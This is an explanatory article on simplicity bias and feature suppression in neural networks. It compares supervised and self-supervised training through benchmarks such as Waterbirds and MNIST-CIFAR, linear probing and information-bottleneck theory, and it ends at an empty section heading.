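# Simplicity bias and feature suppression: why training on labels can ignore features that self-supervised learning captures

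## Labels, features and representations

Simplicity bias is the tendency of trained neural networks to rely on simple features of their input when more complex ones would predict as well or better. A feature here is any property that varies between examples, such as an object's shape, its colour or the scenery behind it. Feature suppression is a related effect: as a network learns the features it needs for its training task, other features become harder to find in the numbers it computes. Both effects do harm mainly when new data differ from the training data, or when someone reuses the network for a task that needs a feature the first task did not. Much of the research compares training on labels, which people supply, with self-supervised learning, which makes its training targets from the input itself.

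### The Waterbirds dataset

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built a now-standard test case. They cut birds out of photographs in an existing collection and pasted them onto scenes of water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). The network is trained to label seabirds and waterfowl "waterbird" and every other species "landbird". In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds appear on water and 95% of the landbirds on land.

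Bird type is therefore the core feature, the feature the user wants the prediction to rely on. The background is a shortcut feature, or spurious feature. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) defines shortcuts as features that predict the label in training but no longer predict it once the conditions of use shift. Which feature counts as core depends on the user's purpose. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, also reversed the task, predicting the background with the bird as the shortcut, and got similar results.

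The two bird types and two backgrounds make four groups. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. Kirichenko and colleagues list the group sizes, and matching these to the 95/5 split gives 184 landbirds on water, 1,057 waterbirds on water and 3,498 landbirds on land. In the test set, each bird type appears equally often on both backgrounds, so there are enough images of the rare combinations to measure performance on them.

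The usual score is worst-group accuracy, which is the network's accuracy on the group where it does worst out of the four. Average accuracy can hide failures on rare groups. A rule that used only the background would score 95% on average, with the groups weighted by their share of the training set, but 0% on both rare groups. Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a common image network pretrained on the large photograph collection ImageNet, and measured 97.3% accuracy on average and 60.0% on the worst group. The same network classified every training image correctly, including the 56 waterbirds on land, but it had not learned a rule that carried over to new exceptions.

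The 60% figure may partly reflect flaws in the dataset. *MaskTune* (2022), a paper on reducing reliance on shortcuts, reports that some landbirds were labelled "waterbird" because of similar species names, and that some background scenes already contained other birds. With both flaws fixed, ordinary training reached 80.8% on the worst group. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) reports three mislabelled species. Training settings also affect the result. Kirichenko and colleagues report 74.9% for ordinary training, while Sagawa and colleagues got 6.7% when they stopped after one pass through the data.

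These corrections shrink the gap between groups but don't eliminate it. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, asked whether such datasets measure what researchers use them for, and Waterbirds passed all their checks. On Waterbirds, ordinary training does worse on some groups than others, competing remedies get different scores, and the ranking of remedies agrees best with rankings from datasets where the shortcut causes similar difficulty. However, the best remedy on Waterbirds came second-worst on another benchmark, NICO++.

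### Shortcuts and simplicity

Simplicity bias first attracted attention as an explanation of why large neural networks succeed on new examples even though they have enough parameters to memorise their training sets. In a 2019 conference paper, Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis argued that networks generalise because they are biased towards simple functions, since many more settings of a network's parameters produce simple functions than complex ones. If the true rule is simple, a network with this bias has a good chance of finding it.

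Simplicity bias also has a drawback, which became clearer in 2020. *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026) recounts that Geirhos and colleagues coined "shortcut learning" for relying on surface regularities instead of learning the intended task, and that Shah and colleagues traced it to simplicity bias. Later work found that simplicity is only part of the explanation. *When Data Imbalance Helps* (2026) summarises research in which the features a network uses depend on both how reliably they indicate the label and how easily the network can extract them from the input.

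*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino et al., 2026) uses one framework to explain how simplicity bias can both help and harm. It treats learning as compression, where the learner minimizes the combined length of two descriptions, one of the rule and one of whatever the rule fails to predict. A complex feature is worth learning only when it shortens the second description by more than it lengthens the first, and the amount it shortens the second grows with the amount of data. More data can therefore make a learner stop relying on a simple shortcut. But when the unreliable cue is the complex one, a small dataset can keep the learner from picking it up.

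### Encoder, head and probe

An image classifier has two parts. The encoder turns an image *x* into a list of numbers *h*, the representation. The head, the final layer, turns *h* into a probability for each label:

p = softmax(*Wh* + *b*)

Here *W* and *b* are learned weights and constants, and softmax turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to one. Supervised training minimises the cross-entropy loss, which for one image is −log p(correct label). If the network gives the correct label a probability of 0.99, the loss is about 0.01. At 0.5 it is 0.69, and at 0.01 it is 4.6. Gradient descent adjusts the encoder and head together, in small steps, to reduce the average loss. The loss depends only on the probability of the correct label, so in a photo of a waterbird, a patch of sea that raises the probability of "waterbird" lowers the loss just as a webbed foot would.

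Self-supervised learning trains the encoder without such labels. One approach hides part of an image and scores the network on how well it fills in the missing part (a reconstruction loss). Another makes two views of each image by augmentation (random changes such as cropping or recolouring). It then scores the network on how well it matches the two views and distinguishes them from other images (a contrastive loss). The user can then transfer the encoder to a labelled task, either by freezing it and training a new head on top or by training it further (fine-tuning).

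A network can fail in its encoder or in its head, because the two are separable. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) reports results for linear heads on frozen CLIP and SigLIP2, two encoders that learned from images paired with text. With the usual 95% match between bird and background in the training data, worst-group accuracy was 61.6% for CLIP and 67.4% for SigLIP2. With a perfect match, it fell to 24.5% and 21.9%. The representations were identical in both conditions, so the whole drop came from the heads.

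*Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) introduced the linear probe, which researchers use to examine a representation by itself. They freeze the network, so that probing doesn't change it, and train a separate linear classifier on the numbers at one layer, using the same softmax formula as the head. The probe's labels can differ from the ones the network trained on. For example, a researcher can train a network to name birds and then probe it for backgrounds. A feature's decodability is the accuracy of a probe trained to predict it.

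That accuracy means little without a baseline. Chance is the obvious one, but probes on an untrained network often score well above chance because even random weights preserve much of the input. In handwritten digit recognition, Alain and Bengio found that passing the images through untrained layers cut a probe's error from 8% to 2%. Without an untrained baseline, a probe's score can be badly misleading. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) probed a network that designs molecules and scored 0.586 on predicting drug-likeness, while an untrained copy scored 0.581. The trained network could do things the untrained one could not, but these probes did not detect the difference.

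A probe for bird type must be trained on data in which bird and background are independent; otherwise it can reach 95% accuracy by using the background. For this reason, Kirichenko and colleagues fit their probes on data with equal numbers from every group. A probe also measures how accessible information is, rather than how much is present. Alain and Bengio found that probe error in a trained ResNet-50 fell from 94% near the input to 31% near the output, even though no layer can add information about the image. The later layers made the classes easier for a linear classifier to separate. A feature that a linear probe misses may therefore still be encoded nonlinearly.

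Finally, a property that a probe can read may play no part in the network's predictions, as Belinkov (2021) stresses in *Probing Classifiers*, a review of probing in language research. He describes a study that trained networks on data where a linguistic property was the same in every example, and so useless for the task. Probes could still learn to read it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, also distinguishes what a probe can decode from what a model depends on.

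### How a feature can relate to the label

Discussions of what labels leave out often run together situations that differ in what the label asks of the network.

Sometimes two features both predict the label. In Waterbirds, the bird always matches the label and the background matches it 95% of the time. MNIST-CIFAR images stack a handwritten digit on a photograph, and both indicate the class. Learning either feature lowers the loss, so if the network neglects one, the cause is some competition between them. When both match the label perfectly, the training data cannot show which one the user meant. More generally, Alavi cites a result that two causal models can produce the same training distribution but differ in which feature will stay reliable.

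In other cases the label tracks one feature and is unrelated to the other. This would be true of Waterbirds if each type of bird appeared equally often on land and water. The background would then not help predict the label, so a network could discard it without doing worse at the task. Discarding it would matter only if someone later needed information about the background. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, tested this situation with synthetic images that varied independently in shape, texture and colour. They trained networks to name one of the three properties and then probed for the other two.

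A label can also be coarser than a distinction that someone needs later. The photographs behind Waterbirds came with species names, which the dataset merges into two labels. Gulls and albatrosses are both labeled as waterbirds, so nothing in the loss requires the network to tell them apart. Species still determines the label, but the network's representation may lose the variation within each label, an outcome known as class collapse.

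Evidence from one of these situations is not enough to draw conclusions about the others. For example, knowing that a network drops an unrelated background does not help determine whether it would drop a bird that predicts the label perfectly.

### Ignored, suppressed or erased

A network ignores a feature if its predictions do not depend on that feature. The direct test is to change the feature, keep the rest of the image the same and check whether the prediction changes. A feature is suppressed if its decodability has fallen below a stated baseline, usually that of the untrained network, and erased if it can be decoded no better than chance. The invented figures below illustrate each outcome for bird type, with a probe trained and tested on balanced data.

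| Bird type is… | Chance | Probe on untrained network | Probe on trained network | Does swapping the bird change the prediction? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| used | 50% | 65% | 95% | yes |
| ignored but well represented | 50% | 65% | 90% | no |
| ignored and suppressed | 50% | 65% | 57% | no |
| erased | 50% | 65% | 50% | no |

The first two rows barely differ in probe accuracy, but the swap separates them. In the third row, training removed some of the information about birds that random weights provided, although an accuracy of 57% against a chance level of 50% could by itself suggest that the network had learned a little about them. A network may still use a suppressed feature, since a faint trace can tip a close decision. If a two-way feature is erased at the layer that feeds the head, however, the network must ignore it, because the head is a linear classifier and cannot use what no linear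 probe can find.

The right baseline also depends on where training began. Most Waterbirds experiments start from an encoder pretrained on ImageNet, so the informative baseline is that encoder before fine-tuning. An untrained network would be too weak a baseline.

Real results seldom match one row exactly. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network on a version of Waterbirds in which bird and background always matched, and its worst-group accuracy was 38.4% on test images that included conflicting backgrounds. On images of birds against plain grey, the same network with its original head scored 94%, close to the 95.5% of a network trained only on grey backgrounds. The class scores for an image were also close to the sum of the scores for its bird and its background taken separately. The bird therefore contributed to the prediction, but a conflicting background often outweighed it. Hermann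 and Lampinen, who trained networks from random weights, got results closer to the third row. Properties that a network had not learned to classify became less decodable than in the untrained network, but stayed above chance.

Authors use "feature suppression" for more than one of these outcomes. Hermann and Lampinen call a feature suppressed if it is less decodable after training than before. *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?* (Robinson, Sun and colleagues, 2021) uses the term in two ways. Its prose is about use, and describes a model that uses some predictive features and ignores the rest. Its formal definition is about the representation, and says that an encoder suppresses a feature if the distribution of the encoder's outputs is the same whatever value the feature takes. This is a very strong condition that amounts to erasure, because no probe could then beat chance.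 The network in the second row of the table fits the prose description but is far from meeting the formal definition.

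## What labels reward and what self-supervised objectives reward

### Sufficient and minimal representations

Averaged over all images, the cross-entropy loss is the mean of −log q(Y | Z). Here Y is the correct label, Z is the representation of the image X, and q is the probability that the head gives to the label. Two quantities from information theory show what lowers this average. The conditional entropy H(Y | X) is the uncertainty about the label that remains when one knows the image, measured in bits if the logarithm has base 2. The mutual information I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X) is the number of bits by which knowing the image reduces uncertainty about the label. The loss then splits into three parts:

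average loss = H(Y | X) + I(X; Y | Z) + head error

The first part depends only on the data, so training cannot change it. The second is information about the label that the image contains but the representation lacks. The head error measures how far the head's probabilities are from the best ones the representation allows. Sevetlidis (2026), in *Loss-Shift Transfer via Bayes Quotients*, states the same identity for the best possible head, whose loss exceeds the minimum by exactly the second part.

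A representation is sufficient for the label if I(Z; Y) = I(X; Y), which makes the second part zero. Any sufficient representation therefore allows the lowest possible loss, provided the head can use it. A sufficient representation is minimal if it has the smallest I(X; Z) of all sufficient representations. *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information* (Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby, 2017) uses these definitions from classical statistics to describe an ideal network layer, which keeps everything in the image that is relevant to the label and nothing else.

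How much information a minimal representation keeps depends on the loss as well as the labels. Sevetlidis (2026), in *Bayes-Sufficient Representations in Supervised Learning*, compares two inputs, one with a 55% probability of having a given label and the other with 95%. If the loss only counts errors, the best guess is the same for both, and a minimal representation merges them. Cross-entropy is minimized by predicting a different probability for each, so a sufficient representation must keep them apart. When the image determines the label with certainty, a minimal representation contains only the label under either loss.

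### What the loss leaves open

A network can retain information that its labels do not require, because the loss does not include I(X; Z) and so does not penalize extra information. *A Fiber Criterion for Representation Identifiability in Supervised Learning* (Sevetlidis, 2026) shows this with a simple construction. It starts with any encoder and head, then adds a number to the representation that records some further feature and that the head ignores. The predictions and the loss stay the same, so two networks can be identical as classifiers even though only one of them retains the background.

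So something else must determine which features a network drops. Possible causes include the width of the representation, the starting weights, penalties added to the loss, and the path that gradient descent takes. Sevetlidis compared several training methods on Waterbirds, choosing versions with similar average accuracy (87.7% to 89.0%). After ordinary training on bird type, a probe could still predict the background with 88.7% accuracy. Forcing the representation through a narrow layer reduced this to 82.1%. Neither figure isolates the effect of the labels, because the encoder started from ImageNet weights and the background helps predict the label in the training set.

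A synthetic experiment in Sevetlidis's paper on Bayes-sufficient representations avoids both complications. The inputs combined a two-way feature that determined the label with an unrelated five-way feature. With a narrow representation, a probe identified the five-way feature with 20.0% accuracy, which is chance, so the encoder had erased that feature, at least as far as the probe could detect. With a wide representation and the same labels, accuracy was 31.3%. An untrained wide network scored 34.7%, so training had only slightly suppressed the feature.

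### A two-bit example

Suppose an image contains only two bits, an object O and a background B, each equally likely to take either value, and the labels name the background. A representation that keeps only B is sufficient and minimal, but one that keeps both bits is also sufficient and can reach the same loss of zero. The first representation lacks H(O | B) bits of information, which is the uncertainty about the object that remains when one knows the background.

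| How often O and B agree | Bits about the object missing from B | Best accuracy at naming the object from B | Accuracy of that rule if O and B become independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (independent) | 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 95% | 0.29 | 95% | 50% |
| 100% | 0 | 100% | 50% |

The middle row comes from −0.95 log₂ 0.95 − 0.05 log₂ 0.05 ≈ 0.29. The missing bits are also the smallest possible excess in cross-entropy loss for a new head trained to name objects on the frozen encoder.

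When the background and object always agree, a representation that keeps only the background lacks no information about the object, because the background identifies it perfectly. Once the correlation breaks, the same representation lacks the full bit, and no new head can recover it. A head fitted to data with 95% agreement then gives the wrong object a probability of 95% half the time, so its average loss is about 2.2 bits, compared with 1 bit for a head that always answers 50%. If the representation had kept both bits, retraining the head would be enough to identify the object.

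### Coarse and fine targets

In work on loss shift, Sevetlidis proves a general theorem about this kind of failure. A loss's Bayes quotient groups together all inputs that have the same best prediction under that loss. One loss is strictly finer than another if its grouping keeps all of the other's distinctions and adds more. Under the theorem, a representation that is minimal for the coarser loss is never sufficient for a strictly finer one, however complex the new head.

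The theorem makes strong assumptions. The distribution of images and labels must stay the same, and each input must have a single best prediction, except on a set of inputs with probability zero. The encoder must be frozen and exactly minimal for the first loss. The theorem compares two losses on the same labels, such as counting errors and cross-entropy, rather than two sets of labels, but similar reasoning applies to coarse and fine labels, such as bird type and species. The conclusion follows almost immediately from assuming minimality, and it is harder to establish how close trained encoders come to being minimal.

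In one of Sevetlidis's experiments, even heavy compression brought an encoder only part of the way to a minimal representation. The encoder had to compress its input into a single noisy number, and it was trained on a classification loss for which only the best guess mattered. A new head on the frozen encoder then predicted probabilities with a loss of 0.516 nats, compared with 0.499 for a network trained on the full input and 0.562 for an exactly minimal representation. The increase over the full-input network was only about a quarter of what exact minimality would cause, and fine-tuning removed nearly all of it.

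### Do deep networks compress irrelevant information?

If training itself drove networks towards minimal representations, the gap in the argument would close. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby claimed that it does. They built on the information bottleneck, a method that Tishby and colleagues proposed in 1999, which chooses a representation to minimise

I(X; Z) − β I(Z; Y)

where β sets how many bits about the input one bit about the label is worth. They trained small networks, with up to seven hidden layers, on a yes-or-no task with 4,096 possible inputs, and sorted each neuron's output into 30 bins to estimate the information in each layer. In a short fitting phase, the layers gained information about the label. In a much longer compression phase, they lost information about the input. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby attributed the second phase to the randomness of stochastic gradient descent, which updates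 the weights on small samples of the data, and suggested that it largely explains why deep networks do not overfit.

Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2019) disputed all three claims in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*. They reproduced the two phases with the original code, but the compression phase disappeared when they replaced the tanh activation function, whose outputs lie between −1 and 1, with the widely used ReLU, which sets negative values to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. With tanh, compression appeared even when they trained on the whole dataset at each step, which removes the randomness. They also found networks that compressed but generalised poorly, and others that generalised well without compressing.

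Much of the disagreement comes from how researchers measure information. In a network that adds no noise, a layer's exact outputs usually distinguish every input. *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020) explains that for several common activation functions, I(X; Z) is then either infinite or a constant that does not depend on the weights. Binning the outputs gives a finite number that can change with the weights, but that number depends on the bins the analyst chooses. As the weights of a tanh network grow, most outputs move towards −1 or 1 and fall into the two end bins, so the measured information drops. Geiger (2020) reviewed this literature in *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers* and found evidence on both sides. Geiger concluded that much of the reported compression is compatible with representations moving closer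 together geometrically, which need not involve a loss of information.

Later work has not settled the general claim. *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2022), a dissertation that defends the original account, lists several studies that observed compression, including one of a ReLU network classifying handwritten digits. *Information Bottleneck Analysis of Deep Neural Networks via Lossy Compression* (2023) also examined a digit classifier and found no clear large-scale compression after fitting. The first period of compression it observed coincided with the rapid fall in the loss. *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* (2025) reports compression phases with five activation functions, but it uses a redefined measure.

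Another experiment by Saxe and colleagues matters more for feature suppression than the dispute over phases. They trained a linear network on 100 inputs, of which 30 affected the target and 70 did not. The network's information about the 70 irrelevant inputs rose and then fell while it was still learning from the other 30, but its total information about the input showed no compression. A network can therefore lose information about an irrelevant feature without showing compression overall, so researchers have to measure features one by one to detect the loss. The network in this experiment was very simple, and the calculation assumed some noise to keep the information finite.

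Measurements on large image networks show that architecture accounts for much of the lost input information. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi, 2026) tested how well a linear decoder could rebuild a layer's input from its output in nine networks trained on ImageNet. In seven of them, the share of input variance the decoder could recover fell from nearly all at the first main convolutional layer to 10–40% at the last. Recoverability fell most consistently as layers squeezed varied input more tightly into a limited number of channels. The difference between trained and random weights varied by architecture.

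### Self-supervised objectives

Shi, Torr and colleagues (2022), in *How Robust Is Unsupervised Representation Learning to Distribution Shift?*, call training on labels "target-driven". They argue that if two features predict the label equally well, this training does not reward a network for learning both. They call self-supervised objectives "input-driven" because these encourage the network to represent the input as accurately as possible. But each self-supervised loss also leaves some features unrewarded.

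In contrastive learning, an encoder turns two augmented views of an image into vectors z and z⁺. The loss is

−log [ exp(sim(z, z⁺)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sim(z, zⱼ)/τ) ]

where sim measures similarity, usually by the cosine of the angle between two vectors. The sum covers z⁺ and views of other images, and the constant τ controls how sharply the loss responds to differences in similarity. This is cross-entropy again, but the target is now the view that came from the same image. A feature lowers the loss if it survives in both views and differs between images. The loss gives no reason to keep whatever the augmentations change. If they recolour every view at random, for instance, colour cannot help with the matching. Cropping can also remove the reward for an object. When one crop shows a bird on a lake and the other shows only the lake, the water can help match them but the bird cannot.

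*From Common Information to Canonical Correlation Analysis and Beyond* (Karakasis and Saad, 2026) describes the general problem of separating what several measurements share from what is private to each. When the measurements come from two cameras or two microphones, what they share depends largely on the world they record. In self-supervised learning, researchers make both views from one sample, so their choice of augmentations determines what the views share.

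In the two-bit example, suppose the augmentations preserve both bits and there are many other images to compare. Keeping O as well as B then lowers the best achievable contrastive loss by H(O | B), which is the information that training on background labels does not reward. If B determines O, H(O | B) is zero and keeping O does not lower the loss further. This is usually not the case for real objects, because they vary in ways that the background does not predict.

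Self-distillation also uses two views but does not compare them with other images. A student network sees one view and predicts a teacher network's output for the other. The loss is

2 − 2 cos(student's prediction, teacher's output)

In BYOL, the teacher's weights are a moving average of the student's past weights. In SimSiam, both networks share the same weights, but gradient descent treats the teacher's output as fixed. Features that the views share can help the student predict that output, and the loss again doesn't reward keeping what the augmentations change. It doesn't require the networks to keep any features, because it is zero if both give every image the same output. In practice, the asymmetry between student and teacher usually prevents this collapse. So whether the representation keeps any features depends on the training procedure, not on the minimum of the loss. A low loss is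 also weak evidence about what the encoder has learned, because agreement between two transformed views can come from the transformations themselves, as Karakasis and Saad warn.

Reconstruction objectives use the image as the target. The usual loss is the squared error,

‖x − x̂‖²

where x̂ is the network's reconstruction. The sum covers either every pixel or, in masked training, only the hidden patches. A feature's reward depends on how much of the variation in pixel values it explains. A lake that fills most of a photograph can therefore matter far more than the shape of a beak, even if a user cares only about the beak. The loss also gives no reason to keep small details that do not help predict the hidden patches. Sevetlidis notes that squared error requires only the average of the possible targets. If a hidden patch could contain any of several textures, the best reconstruction is a blur.

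Language models most often train on next-token prediction, where a token is a word or part of a word:

−Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Next-token prediction trains a model as a classifier whose label at each position is the next token, so the labels together make up the whole text. Any feature of the earlier text that helps predict a later token lowers the loss, though only slightly if it rarely helps. Details that have no bearing on what follows don't lower it.

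Broadly trained networks can keep much information that a particular answer does not need. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) asked three vision-language models, which answer questions about images in text, whether a certain object was present in an image. The answer was only yes or no, but linear probes on the models' hidden states could recover the colours and materials of other objects with near-perfect accuracy. These models had been trained to answer many kinds of question, so the experiment does not show what a network trained only on that one question would keep.

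### How much each target demands

An encoder can lower a cross-entropy loss by at most I(X; Y), which cannot exceed the entropy of the target. The target's entropy therefore gives a rough scale for comparing targets.

| Target for one image | Upper limit |
|---|---|
| One of two labels | 1 bit |
| One of 1,000 classes | 10 bits |
| The matching view among 4,096 | 12 bits |
| A ten-word caption from a 10,000-word vocabulary | 133 bits |
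| The raw pixels of a 224 × 224 colour image | 1.2 million bits |

The real amounts are lower. Waterbirds labels contain about 0.78 bits each, because landbirds outnumber waterbirds in the training set. Grammar makes the words of a caption partly predictable, and neighbouring pixels tend to be alike. The scale measures only the amount of information, not which features provide it. In contrastive learning, for example, a code of 20 independent bits would give almost every image in a set of 4,096 its own value. An encoder could therefore in principle come close to the minimum loss with any 20 such bits that survive augmentation, whether they described birds or scenery.

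Sevetlidis tested a small part of this scale, roughly 5 to 8 bits, with wildlife photographs from iNaturalist. The labels named one of 40 families, 106 genera or 277 species. Sevetlidis trained each encoder from ImageNet weights on one set of labels, then used a linear probe to predict the species from its representation. Species accuracy was 46.2% before this training, 42.9% after training on families, 49.1% after genera and 54.2% after species. Family labels therefore slightly suppressed species information, while genus labels increased it even though they do not separate species within a genus. When the representation had 64 numbers instead of 512, species accuracy after training on families was 31.5%, still far above the chance level of 0.4%.

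## Which of several predictive features a classifier uses

When two features each predict the label perfectly, the loss does not determine which one a network will use. Researchers study this choice by building datasets in which they control how well each feature predicts the label and how hard it is to learn.

### Slabs, digits and photographs

*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) defines a feature as simpler if its decision boundary needs fewer straight pieces to classify as accurately as the feature allows. The paper's linear feature has values between −1 and −0.1 for one class and between 0.1 and 1 for the other, so a single cut at zero separates the classes. In a slab feature, the two classes occupy alternating stretches of the line, called slabs, so five slabs need four cuts and seven need six.

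They combined these parts into inputs with 50 coordinates. One dataset had one linear coordinate and 49 five-slab coordinates, and another had one five-slab coordinate and 49 seven-slab coordinates. Each coordinate alone predicted the label perfectly. The image version, MNIST-CIFAR, stacks a handwritten zero above a photograph of a car for one class, and a one above a photograph of a truck for the other. The digit is the simple feature. The photograph is harder to classify but almost sufficient to predict the label, since GoogLeNet, a standard network, reached 95.4% accuracy on the photographs alone.

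Shah and colleagues randomised one feature in the test data to find out whether a trained network used it. For example, they replaced each digit with one drawn at random from either class and left the photograph and label unchanged. They measured the AUC (here the area under the precision-recall curve), which shows how well the network's scores separate the classes. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect.

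| Training data | AUC with the simple feature randomised | AUC with all complex features randomised |
|---|---|---|
| One linear coordinate, 49 five-slab | 0.49–0.51 | 1.00 |
| One five-slab coordinate, 49 seven-slab | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| MNIST-CIFAR | 0.50–0.52 | 1.00 |

The networks ignored every complex feature. Randomizing the complex features barely changed even the networks' raw scores. The result held for fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks on the synthetic data, and for four standard image networks on MNIST-CIFAR. It also held when there were 249 complex features and only one simple one.

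The networks could learn the complex features. When Shah and colleagues removed the linear coordinate, the same networks learned the slabs from the same number of examples and reached 100% accuracy. Changing the optimiser, the activation function or the amount of regularisation did not affect the networks' reliance on the linear coordinate, but changing the starting weights did. Networks that had first learned to classify by slabs still relied partly on them after training on data with a linear coordinate.

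Shah and colleagues also proved a version of the result for a network with one hidden layer. The inputs have *d* coordinates: one is linear, one has three slabs, and the rest are noise. After a few steps of gradient descent, the weights on the linear coordinate are roughly √*d* times as large as those on the slab coordinate, which have hardly moved from their random starting values. This happens even if the gap between the classes is much narrower on the linear coordinate.

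Relying on one feature doesn't reduce accuracy while all the features agree, but it makes a network easy to fool. A classifier that combined all 50 coordinates would change its answer only if many of them changed. When Shah and colleagues searched for a small change that would fool an MNIST-CIFAR network on images in general, 99.3% of the change they found was in the digit's pixels.

### Ensembles and adversarial training

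An ensemble averages the predictions of several separately trained networks, which helps if the networks make different mistakes. Shah and colleagues tested ensembles on data where a noisy linear coordinate allowed at most 75% accuracy and each seven-slab coordinate allowed 100%. Every network relied on the linear coordinate and misclassified the same examples, so ensembles of three, five and ten networks stayed at 75%. When all the features were instead five-slab coordinates, different networks used different coordinates, and combining ten networks improved accuracy by about 20%.

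Adversarial training alters each training input, within a set limit, in whatever way most increases the loss. It was meant to make a network rely on more features to withstand these alterations. On data with ten five-slab and ten seven-slab coordinates, small alterations led the networks to combine several five-slab coordinates, but the networks still ignored the seven-slab ones. Withstanding larger alterations required both kinds of coordinates, but training failed and accuracy stayed at 50%.

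On MNIST-CIFAR, adversarial training raised accuracy on altered images from almost zero to at least 98%. Shah and colleagues report that the networks still ignored the photographs, but their table seems to contradict this. It lists accuracy near 50% after randomising the photographs, for both ordinary and adversarial training. In their other tests, randomising the photographs did not cause a similar drop for ordinarily trained networks, so the column probably shows the results of randomising the digits.

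### An easy feature that is less reliable

A bias towards simple features can also lower accuracy on data like the training data. In another dataset from Shah and colleagues, the linear coordinate was uninformative for 10% of examples, so a classifier using it alone could reach only 95% accuracy. Any one of the 49 seven-slab coordinates was enough for 100%. Small fully connected networks again used only the linear coordinate. The best networks from 180 combinations of training settings scored 94–95% on test data, and about 50% when that coordinate was randomised. They classified 98–99.9% of the training examples correctly, so they had memorised many of the training examples that the linear coordinate misclassified instead of learning to use a seven-slab coordinate.

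Hermann and Lampinen measured how much a network relies on an easy feature when a harder one predicts the label more reliably. Their inputs were strings of 32 bits. Half of the bits carried an easy feature that a single linear layer could extract, and the other half carried a hard one based on XOR. XOR is true when exactly one of two bits is 1, and no linear layer can compute it. The hard feature matched the label 90% of the time, while the easy one's match rate varied from 50% (chance) to 100%. They trained five-layer networks on 256 examples, then tested the networks' reliance on each feature using data where the other was uninformative.

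When the easy feature predicted the label poorly, the networks used the hard one, so 256 examples were enough to learn it. But when the easy feature was right 80% of the time, the networks already relied on it more than on the hard one. If the two features' errors are independent, the most accurate rule here is to follow the hard feature whenever the two disagree. Relying more on the easy feature therefore made the networks less accurate than they could have been.

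### Measures of simplicity

Shah and colleagues' definition is exact but hard to apply outside constructed data, because nobody knows how many straight pieces it takes to separate photographs of cars from photographs of trucks. Hermann and Lampinen found that networks favoured whichever feature a linear probe could decode more accurately from the untrained network. Researchers can check this in advance on any dataset with labels for both features, but the result depends on the architecture as well as the data.

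Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, measured the trained network instead of the feature. Their criterion is that its output depends on only a few directions in the input:

f(Px₁ + P⊥x₂) ≈ f(x₁)

Here P keeps a small number of directions and P⊥ keeps all the others. The network should give nearly the same output if the components in the other directions come from a different example. This counts as a bias only if a second network can classify well using just those other directions.

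They applied the test to small networks trained on the frozen representations of a ResNet-50, which have 2,048 numbers per image. On Waterbirds, replacing all but three directions reduced accuracy only from 91.9% to 91.5%, while replacing those three reduced it to 62.5%. On MNIST-CIFAR, replacing all but one direction reduced accuracy from 99.7% to 94.2%. Replacing the other directions changed the output scores more than the accuracy, by about 25% on Waterbirds and 39% on MNIST-CIFAR, so those directions still had some influence. The test does not identify what the directions represent, so the three on Waterbirds could carry information about the bird, the background or both.

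*Trapped by simplicity* (Peters, Deng and colleagues, 2026) uses sensitivity, a standard measure for functions of bits. Sensitivity is the sum, over all input bits, of the probability that flipping the bit changes the output. Earlier work had found that Transformers, the architecture behind most language models, tend to learn functions with low sensitivity.

Three examples show that these measures can rank the same functions differently. A majority function computes whether most of the bits are 1, and a parity function whether the number of 1s is odd.

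| Function | Straight pieces in the boundary | Directions needed | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of one bit | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Majority of 101 bits | 1 | 1 | 8.0 |
| Parity of 4 bits | 4 | 1 | 4 |

The majority function is simpler than the parity function by number of pieces but more complex by sensitivity. Counting directions gives the same result for all three functions, because each depends on a single number (one bit or the sum of several). For the same reason, this measure cannot rank a linear coordinate above a seven-slab one. It can only show that a network uses one coordinate when it could use fifty. Morwani and colleagues needed a separate theorem to establish which coordinate the network uses. For a broad class of data in which features are independent once the label is known, they proved that very wide one-hidden-layer networks end up using only the linear coordinate, provided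 training converges and some technical conditions hold.

Another measure compares how strongly a network's output responds to low frequencies in an image, which are gradual changes across it, and to high frequencies, which are fine detail. Chang, Wang and Sun (2025), in *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, took a higher ratio of low-frequency to high-frequency response as a sign of stronger simplicity bias. They fine-tuned versions of CLIP with progressively smoother activation functions, which should make the networks simpler. With a ResNet-50 encoder, the ratio rose from 1.59 to 2.42, while an older measure, based on how much the output varies along a path between two images, stayed at 0.31–0.32. Chang and colleagues argue that output variation cannot distinguish a complex function from a simple one with large outputs. With a larger encoder, however, the frequency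 ratio rose, fell and then rose again.

Marty and colleagues measure a feature's complexity in bits, based on how quickly a network learns it. They train a network on data in which only that feature predicts the label, then add up the extra loss the network has before it learns the feature. This measure applies to any feature that researchers can isolate, but it does not explain why some features are easier to learn than others.

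The disagreements between definitions may matter less in practice than the bit functions suggest. *Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026) surveys the competing definitions and argues that they all reflect how much information it takes to describe a function, so they probably agree on most features outside carefully constructed cases.

### Predictivity and availability

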